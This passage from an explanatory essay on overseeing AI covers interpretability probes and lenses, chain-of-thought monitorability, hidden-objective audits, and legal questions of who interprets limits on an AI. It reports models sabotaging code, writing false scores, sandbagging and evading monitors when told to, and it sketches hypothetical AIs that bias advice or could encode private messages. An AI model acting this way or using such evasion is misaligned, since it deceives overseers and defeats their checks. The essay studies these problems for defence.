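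In September 2026 OpenAI said it would match Anthropic's commitment to embed outside evaluators. METR's assessment of Anthropic the following month shows what longer access can achieve and how redactions can make an assessment less useful to outsiders. Both companies' pledges are voluntary. Illinois now has a law requiring audits. Such a requirement takes away a company's choice about whether to be audited, but the company may still influence the audit by choosing the auditor or deciding which records to hand over.

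The same terms should apply to an AI monitor. Its evaluators need to know which company trained it, on what data, and who can update it, because an update could introduce a flaw that earlier tests would not have found. The commission should hold the contract and a frozen copy of the version it tested. If the proposer's company withdraws the monitor's access, the power should shut off automatically, as it would if the company turned away an inspector.

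## Reading the AI's internal workings

Logs record only what the proposer has done and written, so a monitor who reads them may find nothing wrong with an AI that is still waiting to act on a secret plan. Interpretability might help people check clause (d), the promise to pursue no undisclosed plans, because it lets them examine the model's internal workings directly instead of relying on what the AI chooses to say.

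A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers, each of which changes them. The last layer produces a score for every possible next word. Anyone who has the model's weights can easily run it and record every activation, but the activations aren't labeled with what they represent.

To check clause (d), a tool would have to detect an aim while the AI was not acting on it. It would have to distinguish a model that has a secret plan from one that is only processing the idea of secret plans, as any model does when it reads a spy novel. It would also have to work even if the proposer knew how the tool worked, since researchers publish their methods.

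### Tools for looking inside

The simplest tool is a probe. Researchers might record a model's activations while it answers 1,000 questions honestly and while it lies, as instructed, in answering 1,000 others. They then find weights w that make w·h, the weighted sum of the numbers in an activation h, high for the lies and low for the honest answers, and calculate the same sum for new answers. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that probes are "really simple, really boring" and that they work. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions probes that detected when models with a planted trigger, such as those trained to write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, were about to misbehave.

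A probe shows that some information is present in the activations, but the model may not be using it. Researchers also need labelled examples to train a probe, and nobody has recordings of the proposer pursuing a secret plan. They would have to use a substitute, such as lies told on instruction, and hope that a secret plan produces similar activations.

Learned features do not need labelled examples. A second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of patterns while using only a few at a time:

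h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …, where most of the a's are zero.

Researchers name each pattern by looking at the texts that activate it. This can reveal something they were not looking for, but the names depend on judgement, and the dictionary may lack the pattern that matters.

Both tools find correlations. To learn whether a pattern affects what the model does, researchers must change it and see what happens. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a Claude model had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" was not in the sentence, but researchers found its pattern partway through the computation. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Tracing a computation like this provides the best available evidence about causes, but it explains only one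 answer to one prompt.

The researchers found the spider with a new tool, the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It looks for internal patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word at some later point, even if the model never says it. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the activation h would alter the model's final internal state, and average this over many positions in 1,000 texts:

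J = average of ∂(final state) / ∂h.

Multiplying an activation by J estimates its usual effect on the final state. The model's last step then converts this estimate into a ranked list of words.

The lens has produced some of the most relevant evidence so far for clause (d). Researchers trained one model to write subtly sabotaged code. When it was given ordinary coding requests, the list at the start of its response included "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud", even where its output looked unremarkable. An unmodified model's list contained no such words. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, "manipulation" appeared while the model was writing false results into a score file.

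Gurnee and colleagues call the patterns the lens finds the "J-space", and they consider the lens approximate and incomplete. It finds only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. According to Anthropic, the J-space makes up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When researchers suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it lost almost all of its ability to reason in several steps.

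This is encouraging about elaborate plans, which would probably need that kind of reasoning, but less so about practised habits. When researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, the model named the wrong language but kept writing good Spanish. Similarly, an AI that had learned to tilt its advice slightly in its own favour might do so without the lens showing anything. Nanda has independently replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights, so the evidence does not come only from Anthropic.

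### When written reasoning becomes harder to monitor

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This is the easiest evidence to read, but because the AI writes it, it only partly meets the requirement of clause (d). The main argument for relying on it is that a model working at the limit of its ability probably needs the text to store intermediate steps, so it cannot easily leave them out.

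A 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called the evidence from a model's chain of thought valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9 per cent on this control, up from 16.1 per cent for Sol. An overseer would prefer a low score, although Forkast calls the rise an improvement.

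When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests undetected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI notes that most of these findings come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra was hiding one line of reasoning inside text about something else. It infers that the danger may be largely limited to tasks that take little reasoning.

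That limit would do little to reassure the commission in the sample proposal. Though planning a hidden data centre might take a lot of reasoning, the AI could leave one line out of a monthly report with almost no reasoning at all.

Changes in model design could make the text reveal even less. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes activations through the same layers several times before producing the next word, so the model can do more work between words. Sources disagree about how much this affected Astra. Forkast blames the design for making Astra's reasoning harder to read. But Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) reports that several safety experts worried mainly that other companies would follow OpenAI's example and take the technique further, until people could not follow any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo,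 a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

The commission could include the model's design in the regime. Engineers with access to the code can count how many times a model loops between words, which is far easier than working out what it is thinking. But a limit on looping would only preserve the opportunity to read the AI's reasoning. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

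### Audits of models with planted aims

Researchers test such methods by giving a model a hidden aim and asking auditors who do not know the aim to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the AI systems that score a model's answers during training. The reward models supposedly gave higher scores to answers with odd features, so the trained model did odd things, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Auditors had to find the single aim behind dozens of these quirks.

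Three of four human teams succeeded. They could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only converse with it. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic later set AI agents the same challenge in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. They gave an agent interpretability tools and a way to search the training data, and found that both were important for winning. The agents tended to fixate on an early guess, so running many in parallel and pooling their findings helped. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) then tested a new tool, which translates activations into ordinary sentences, with auditors without access to the training data.

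| Auditors of the model with the hidden motive | What they could use | How often they found it |
|---|---|---|
| Three human teams | Weights and training data | 3 of 3 |
| One human team | Conversation only | 0 of 1 |
| One AI agent (Bricken and colleagues) | Conversation, training data and interpretability tools | 13 per cent |
| Many AI agents with pooled findings (Bricken and colleagues) | The same | 42 per cent |
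| AI auditor (Anthropic) | Interpretability tools including the new translator, no training data | 12 to 15 per cent |
| AI auditor (Anthropic) | Other interpretability tools, no training data | Under 3 per cent |

The last two rows are most relevant to clause (d). The earlier interpretability tools helped mainly by leading auditors back to the training data that had caused the quirks. Anthropic warns that in real cases this data may be extremely rare, and that a quirk may not come from any particular data. The translator found the motive in the activations themselves, which is an advance, but it failed at least 85 per cent of the time.

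A test on one model with one motive may not show how well a method works on others. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained in each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two kinds of training to stop the model from confessing. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

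With conversation alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without using the model's internal workings. A helper AI wrote many varied openings, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text instead of replying as an assistant. Interpretability tools helped on the easier models, where they raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the hardest models, which were trained on example conversations and penalised for confessing, average success across all the tools was 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

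The investigator did poorly partly because it used the tools badly, often ignoring a useful tool or following a false lead. One interpretability method was supposed to make the models more honest, but it led them to admit to faults they did not have, and the success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. In another case, a dictionary of learned features pointed to programming problems and their expected answers, which was close to the planted habit of writing code that merely passes the tests. The investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the habit. A better investigator might do more with the same evidence, so these figures are not an upper limit on what interpretability can find.

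The scoring was also generous, because the investigator could make ten guesses about each model and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. A commission that received ten accusations, at least nine of them wrong, would not know which one to act on.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) checked for false accusations. A person working with an AI agent identified three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had no training in concealment, and five models is a very small sample. A method that caught only 37 per cent of such saboteurs would catch all three about one time in twenty, and a method that wrongly accused half of all harmless models would clear both a quarter of the time.

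### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the commission thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the proposer has a hidden aim. It has a test that flags 95 per cent of models with hidden aims (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5 per cent of models without them. Out of 1,000 such proposers, 100 would have a hidden aim. The test would flag 95 of them and also 45 of the 900 honest ones. The chance that a flagged proposer has a hidden aim is therefore

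95 / (95 + 45) ≈ 68 per cent.

The test would clear 860 proposers, five of which would have hidden aims. The chance that a cleared proposer has one is

5 / (5 + 855) ≈ 0.6 per cent.

A flag is therefore a reason to investigate further and to pause anything irreversible, though almost a third of flagged proposers would be innocent. A clean result cuts the estimated risk from one in ten to about one in 170, but only if the test's sensitivity is 95 per cent. Researchers can measure sensitivity only on models whose aims they already know, which in practice means aims they planted. The next table keeps the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent and shows the effect of lower sensitivity to aims that arise on their own.

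| Sensitivity to real hidden aims | Chance of a hidden aim after a flag | Chance of a hidden aim after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 68 per cent | 0.6 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 53 per cent | 5.5 per cent |
| 15 per cent | 25 per cent | 9.0 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |

In the bottom row, the test flags honest and dishonest proposers equally often, so the commission learns nothing from either result. The row above uses roughly the success rate that Anthropic's auditors had with the activation translator. If a single run with that success rate found nothing, the commission should feel hardly any safer.

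Repeating the test would help little, just as inspectors gain little from using the same method every month. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the test cannot detect real hidden aims, and so flags models that have them no more often than honest models. Otherwise, it detects real aims as well as planted ones. One clean result would then lower the chance of a hidden aim to 2.6 per cent, and nine more would lower it only to 2.2 per cent, even if random errors were independent between tests.

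There are good reasons to expect planted aims to be easier to find than aims that develop gradually during training. Researchers usually plant an aim by giving a finished model brief extra training on one subject, which changes a small, readable part of its internal representations. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) found that these changes are concentrated enough for auditors to isolate planted behaviours by comparing the model's weights with those of the original. An aim that developed over all of a model's training might be spread much more widely, and there might be no earlier version without the aim to compare against.

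Researchers may also tune their tools to the planted cases. Bricken and colleagues used the model with the hidden motive both to develop and to test their agents, and warn that this may have made the results unrepresentative. A proposer that knew how the tools worked could also avoid the patterns they detect.

Planted cases can be harder than real ones in some ways, since Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess and a real AI might have had no such training. The commission could reduce the uncertainty by getting planted models from several teams that use different methods, and by keeping some of the models secret until it has chosen its tools. It should base its estimate on the worst results, because it does not know which planted models are most like the proposer.

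### Whether interpretability can give strong assurance

The optimistic argument is that a sufficiently capable deceiver can say whatever its overseers want to hear, but faking its internal processes seems much harder. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that interpretability could make safeguards more reliable. For example, developers now discover jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safety training, only by trying them. Amodei thinks that if developers could look inside a model, they might be able to block jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has.

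Nanda once accepted this argument but now thinks it holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability cannot meet either (*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, 2025). Models seem to store more concepts than they have dimensions, so the patterns that represent those concepts overlap, and the best tools for separating them introduce errors of their own. These problems would remain even if no model tried to hide anything.

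Proving that something is absent is harder still. If researchers understood 99 per cent of a model, a hidden plan could be in the other 1 per cent. One reader replied to Nanda that people could run only the part they understood. Another answered that existing explanations address only tiny parts of a model, and account for perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of those parts.

Nanda still wants interpretability to be one of many imperfect safeguards. He expects it to make different errors from behavioural tests, so using both should catch more than either alone. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) describes his team's shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole models towards work that it can test on specific safety problems. He is unsure how far his pessimism extends, because he cannot predict what large numbers of advanced AI systems might discover if they worked on the problem.

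The discussion of his post included one argument for looking inside the model. Companies put much more effort into making a commercial model sound friendly than researchers put into the manner of a test model. A commercial model's words may therefore be more misleading than those of the planted models, while its activations have been under less pressure. If so, the finding that conversation-based tools beat interpretability may not hold for a real proposer. Interpretability would lose some of this advantage if developers rewarded models during training for clean readings from interpretability tools, since a model might then learn to produce those readings without changing its aims.

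Nanda's case has held up somewhat unevenly. He suggested that reading the chain of thought was probably a better first choice than interpretability, but Astra has made that look less certain. The activation translator and the Jacobian lens have also found things that older tools missed. Neither tool comes close to supporting the claim that a model has no hidden aim, which is what clause (d) requires. A commission can reasonably use interpretability to discover that the promise is false, but it should not yet treat finding nothing as confirmation that the promise is true.

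### Seeing the reasoning without understanding it

Better tools would reduce opacity by showing people more of what the AI is computing, but the computation might remain incomprehensible even if they could see all of it. For example, one mathematician gave up on an OpenAI paper about one of his favourite problems, although he had every line of the argument in front of him.

Rost explains why this matters politically using the philosopher John Rawls's idea of public reason, which requires those who hold power to justify it with reasons that all citizens can follow. If citizens cannot understand a governing AI's reasons, Rost doubts that better institutional design can meet this requirement, and he thinks political theory would have to find another basis for legitimate authority. He also notes that current interpretability methods pick out individual features of a model without explaining its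 decisions. Researchers may close that gap, but it is less clear that they could compress an explanation of a very advanced plan into something a person could understand.

Clause (d) can sometimes be checked without fully understanding the AI. Someone who cannot follow a poker player's strategy can still see that he has a card up his sleeve. Similarly, a commission might detect that an AI was concealing information from it without knowing what the information was for. This is the best hope for using interpretability on a system far more capable than people, because concealment may look much the same inside the model whether the plan behind it is simple or complicated.

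The hope fails for a plan that conceals nothing. Suppose the AI publishes its entire strategy for running the electricity network in a million pages, and nobody realises that the strategy will eventually leave the network unable to operate without the AI. The AI has disclosed everything, so it has followed clause (d) to the letter. An honest proposer could do this by accident. The drafters should therefore require the AI to act only on plans whose main effects it has explained in terms that people can test, and accept that this will rule out some good plans.

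Translating an AI's internal states into words can also hide how much people have failed to understand. The Jacobian lens describes every state with entries from the model's existing vocabulary, so a concept with no entry of its own will appear as a list of the entries closest in meaning, or not at all. A reader might mistake the list for a complete description.

### When AI builds the tools and explains the findings

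The newest tools bring back the dependence that interpretability was supposed to remove. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how the activation translator works. They start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. If h is the original and ĥ is the reconstruction, training reduces the squared distance between them,

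‖h − ĥ‖².

A description scores highly if the second copy can rebuild the activations from it. The versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations, so the descriptions left out a substantial part.

The researchers acknowledge that nothing in this score requires the description to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. The descriptions stay readable because the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far. In principle, two copies of a deceptive model could settle on a private code in which an innocent phrase stood for something else. Nobody has found such a code, but the tool's ordinary errors could make one hard to notice. For example, its account of a couplet about a rabbit included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket",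 which was nowhere in the text.

Researchers can check some of the tool's output. In the rabbit example, they changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own state. When they added it at sufficient strength, the model changed its rhyme as predicted about half the time. This shows that the description had captured something the model used. Claims about a model's beliefs are harder to confirm because researchers have no independent record of those beliefs. They can only check whether the readings vary as expected, for example whether signs that the model suspects a test become rarer when the test is more realistic.

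The commission should ask the same two questions about each interpretability tool that it asked about the monthly reports. Could people still use it if the proposer were switched off, and would they notice if the proposer lied? A probe that the commission's own engineers trained would pass both tests if they had the proposer's weights, though it might not detect what they intended. A translator built from copies of the proposer might still run after the original was switched off, but it would fail the second test wherever people had no other way to check its descriptions.

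AI can also influence which findings reach people. The translator writes hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation it reads, so using it on everything would take too much computation. At 300 for each activation, explaining a single layer's activations for a 10,000-word report would take about three million words, so a person or an AI has to choose where to look and what to summarise. If an AI with the proposer's aims or blind spots makes those choices, people may see only the harmless parts. AI auditors from other developers would help to the extent that their errors were independent of the proposer's.

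According to Treutlein and colleagues, Anthropic already uses Claude models to help assess whether its new models are safe. This is reasonable while people can repeat a sample of the work and compare the results. It would become much riskier if only the AI could judge whether a new interpretability tool worked, because the AI would then have invented the tool used to examine it.

The commission can keep some control by choosing at random which activations to examine and storing them before the proposer learns of the choice. Its engineers should test every AI-built tool on models with planted aims that the AI has never seen. They should confirm important findings by predicting for themselves what a change to the model's internal state will do, then making the change. They also need to know that the weights they are studying belong to the model the company is running, since a substituted model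 would be the equivalent of the decoy warhead. If only the proposer can explain a finding, the commission should treat the explanation as a lead and look for a consequence that people can test.

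## Deciding who interprets the rules

Suppose the commission in the sample proposal has a complete, accurate record of what the AI says to officials. It still cannot tell whether the AI has obeyed clause (c), the ban on undue influence over political decisions, until somebody decides which conversations count as undue influence. The power to decide what a rule means in a disputed case is called interpretive authority, and the proposal gives it to the AI.

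A violation enters the official record only if someone notices the act and the interpreter then rules it a violation. If these two steps have probabilities d and j, a violation is recorded with probability d × j. Suppose monitoring is perfect (d = 1) but the interpreter rules against the AI for only one violation in a hundred (j = 0.01). A clean record is then no better evidence of compliance than one from an honest interpreter whose monitors find one violation in a hundred. If the interpreter never rules against the AI, a clean record is no evidence of compliance.

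### Three acts a good lawyer could defend

The AI would not need absurd arguments to clear itself under clause (c). Suppose the commission's record includes these three acts.

A minister asks the AI how to lower electricity prices. It finds nine options and lists five, leaving out the four that would make the grid less dependent on AI. In its defence, the AI could say that a briefing has to be short, that the four options were the slowest and most expensive, and that human civil servants make such choices every day.

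A legislator asks an AI how a bill restricting AI would affect her district. The AI truthfully answers that the district would lose about 4,000 jobs, and she votes against the bill. Legislators whose districts would gain jobs do not ask, so the AI tells them nothing. The AI could argue that she asked a direct question and that an adviser should not hide relevant facts from an elected representative.

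Suppose the government invites comments on a plan for new data centres, and the AI helps draft one for anyone who asks. Of the 100,000 comments it drafts, 90,000 support the plan, because people who use the AI tend to like it. The AI could say that it gave everyone the same help, and that turning supporters away would have meant taking sides.

A human lawyer could make any of these arguments in good faith. But the defence of the briefing relies on the principle that an adviser must decide what people need to know, while the defence of the jobs figure relies on the principle that an adviser must not hold back relevant facts. An interpreter who can choose the principle after the act can excuse almost anything. The commission could make this harder by publishing its reasons for every ruling and applying them to later cases. The AI would then have to explain why the two cases differ, though a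 very capable lawyer could probably find a difference.

### Judges with an interest in the result

Lawyers have an old maxim that nobody should be the judge in their own case. In 1610 the English judge Edward Coke applied it to the College of Physicians, which had fined and imprisoned Thomas Bonham for practising medicine in London without its licence. The college's officers had acted as both judges and parties, and the college kept half of the fines. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside a decision by the Lord Chancellor because he owned shares in the company that had won, although nobody seriously suspected that the shares had influenced him. The rule suits an AI well because it doesn't require proof of bias, which might be very hard to get.

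The maxim has an exception for necessity. In *United States v. Will* (1980), the US Supreme Court ruled on a dispute about federal judges' pay because every judge who could have heard the case had a similar interest in it. An AI's case is different because plenty of people have no stake in it. If the AI claims the exception on the grounds that nobody else understands its influence well enough to judge it, that lack of knowledge is a reason to give people better advice or a simpler rule before letting the AI judge itself.

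States often interpret their own duties, because many treaties provide no court to settle disputes. Leo Gross argued in *States as Organs of International Law and the Problem of Autointerpretation* (1953) that a state may then read the treaty for itself, but its reading does not bind other states, so neither reading is final when two states disagree. This gives weaker states some protection, because they can reject a stronger state's reading and explain why. People facing an advanced AI might be unable to form a competing interpretation of a technical clause. The AI's reading would then be final in practice, even if the document said that the reading was not binding.

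Some treaties go further and contain self-judging clauses, which let a state decide for itself whether an exception applies. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel considered the scope of such a clause in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019). Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to reach Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia relied on an exception for action that a state "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if it takes the action in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". Russia argued that the panel had no power to review its decision. The United States, which was not a party to the dispute, agreed that the exception was self-judging.

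The panel disagreed. It held that the words "considers necessary" did not cover the whole exception. Whether an emergency existed was a question of fact, which the panel could decide for itself. Russia could largely define its own essential security interests, but it had to do so in good faith and describe them clearly enough to show that they were genuine. The further a situation was from war, the more a state would have to explain. Its measures also had to be at least a plausible way of protecting those interests. Russia won because the panel found that its relations with Ukraine had been an emergency since 2014 and that the restrictions were plausibly connected with it.

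Drafters of an AI regime could borrow this structure. Suppose the AI wants permission to talk to officials without keeping a record whenever it "considers this necessary in an emergency". Russia's reading would let the AI decide everything. Under the panel's reading, the commission would decide whether there was an emergency, and the AI would have to explain which interest it was protecting and how secrecy helped. The drafters should also define an emergency by facts people can see, such as a declared epidemic or a power cut affecting a million homes. The panel could recognise a conflict between Russia and Ukraine without relying on Russia, but only the AI might be able to confirm an "emergency in the network".

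The plausibility test would be much weaker against an AI than against a government, because an AI that could write a convincing reason for almost any act would rarely fail it. Governments sometimes do fail it. In 2020 another panel found no plausible connection between Saudi Arabia's security and its failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster.

An outside judge also helps little if the losing party can ignore the ruling. In 2022, WTO panels rejected the American claim that an emergency justified tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States refused to remove the tariffs and appealed to a body that could not hear the case because it had blocked the appointment of that body's members.

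### Precise rules and broad standards

Drafters can reduce the need for interpretation by writing precise rules. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow compared a rule against driving faster than 55 miles an hour with a standard against driving at an excessive speed. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a judge fills in much of a standard's content afterwards. Rules take more work to write, but people can predict and apply them more easily. Lawmakers should therefore prefer rules for acts that happen often and in similar ways, and standards for rare and varied ones.

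Suppose it takes 500 hours to write a detailed rule and one hour to apply it to each case. A standard takes 20 hours to write and 25 hours to apply. For n cases, the rule costs less in total if

500 + n < 20 + 25n,

which is true when there are more than 20 cases. The AI might advise officials thousands of times a day, so the drafters should write rules for its ordinary contacts with them. Those rules could require a record of every conversation, forbid gifts and campaign work, and bar the AI from advising on laws that regulate it. Limits on hardware are precise rules of the same sort.

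The ban on advising about AI laws would cover the jobs figure, because the legislator had asked about a bill restricting AI. It would not cover the briefing on electricity, although electricity policy may matter just as much to the AI. Precise rules often miss cases their drafters did not imagine, and a capable AI would look for such cases. A standard such as "undue influence" could cover all three acts, but somebody would have to judge what is undue.

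Kaplow pointed out that this contrast isn't inevitable, because a sufficiently detailed rule could cover as many situations as a standard, though it would take more work to write and learn. An AI could remove most of the work of writing. Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett, in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), expected machines to turn broad legal goals into a specific instruction for each situation. Under clause (c), however, an AI that wrote 100,000 detailed instructions about influence would have decided 100,000 times what "undue" meant. Once people found the right instruction, they could apply it, but they could hardly judge whether the whole collection favoured the AI.

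A mixture seems better. The drafters would write short rules for common acts and keep a broad ban on undue influence for the rest, with people deciding how the ban applies. Their rulings would gradually turn parts of that standard into rules, as Kaplow notes precedent does in courts.

### How steadily language models read the law

If people cannot handle all the disputes, the commission might ask a language model to interpret the rules. Experiments suggest that the model's answer could depend heavily on how the commission asks, or even on how many times it asks.

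In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme asked three models which side should win in 500 hard questions from real cases. They repeated each question in identical words, with the models set to be as free of randomness as possible. Claude 3.5 changed its answer at least once on about 11 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43 per cent and Gemini 1.5 on about half. All three models are now old, so these figures are a poor guide to how stable current models are.

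Jonathan Choi found in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) that models' judgements about legal meaning were highly sensitive to the phrasing of the prompt. He warned that a judge who wanted a particular result could try different prompts until one produced it. *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), by Abhishek Purushothama and colleagues, also found that changing the format of a question could reverse a model's conclusion. The models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with people's judgements about the same texts.

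This would give whoever wrote the question a large advantage. If 30 per cent of possible wordings produced an answer in the proposer's favour, a proposer who privately tried ten independent wordings would have about a 97 per cent chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of getting at least one favourable answer. The commission should write the question itself, ask it in many forms and publish all the answers.

Newer models can be much more consistent on some problems. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-5 a case about which state's law applied to a car accident. In an earlier experiment, 61 US federal judges had decided the same case. GPT-5 reached what the researchers considered the legally correct result every time, compared with 52 per cent for the judges. Some judges may have departed from the law because they thought it would produce an unfair result, so a perfect score does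 not necessarily make GPT-5 the better judge.

An interpreter can also be consistently biased. None of these experiments involved a model ruling on limits to its own power. The commission could partly test for bias by giving a model pairs of cases that differ only in whether the proposer or a rival committed the act. If the model excused the proposer more often, the commission would know not to use it. Equal treatment would be less conclusive, because the model might recognise the test or favour a reading that helps all AI systems.

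### A company that rewrote its own promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a real example of a party interpreting and amending limits on itself. The company first published this voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

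Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that general promise. It separates the company's plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but this duty ends when "we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them.

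In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold. For example, models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high. Governments had also acted more slowly than the company had hoped. Anthropic added that one company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards, and cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". The policy also says that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace.

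Anthropic could have kept the wording of its old promise by defining future safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet. It says it rejected this option because loose definitions would have undermined the policy's intended spirit. An open amendment is better than a quiet reinterpretation because outsiders can compare the two versions and object.

The criticism is that a promise does little to bind a company that can remove it when keeping it looks burdensome. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in governing the company. Nobody outside these bodies can veto a change. A company could also cite competition as a reason to drop a promise in almost any year, and the new policy lets Anthropic judge for itself whether it is still ahead. These objections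 do not show that Anthropic acted in bad faith. Its argument about pausing alone may be correct, in which case a single company should not have made the original promise.

The revision also replaced some rules with standards. Earlier versions listed the controls required at particular levels. Version 3.0 calls such lists "overly rigid" for future models and asks instead for a strong argument about risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, and the officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good assessment, and says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

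Smaller changes also show how a party can resolve doubts about its own rules. Anthropic (2026) states in the policy's public record of updates that it once finished its evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It reported the lapse, judged the risk minimal, clarified how to measure the interval and extended it to six months. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard for that level by excluding more kinds of insider attack from its scope. In April 2026 it explained that a threshold about doubling the rate of progress referred to overall AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. The threshold is probably harder to reach under that reading, because progress also depends on computing power.

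These rulings may all have been reasonable, and outsiders know about the late evaluations only because Anthropic disclosed them. Anthropic has also given up some control in other updates. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request external reviews and has had to approve the reviewers. But the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still has the company's officer interpret the rules.

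### One threshold, several readings

In late 2026, people disagreed about whether Anthropic had met the threshold on doubling the rate of progress. To meet it, Anthropic must "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would see in two at a baseline pace, and automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report on this point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on the private version and other internal data. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) gives her own reading of the policy and of METR's published findings. She works at METR but took no part in its assessment.

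| Date | Source | Conclusion about the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | AI was speeding up research, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| August | Private version, as Brinsa describes it | The central estimate was just below 2, but a figure above 2 was plausible |
| 5 November | METR | Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July |
| 6 November | Cotra | Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already |
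| 9 November | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met it, though the assessment was uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic's stock-market filing | Anthropic had met it, based on what it expected from future models |

METR could not settle the question even with unusually good access. It used the private report's figures to calculate that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July. Better data would narrow the dispute, but someone would still have to decide which indicators count, what the baseline is and how much of the increase to attribute to AI.

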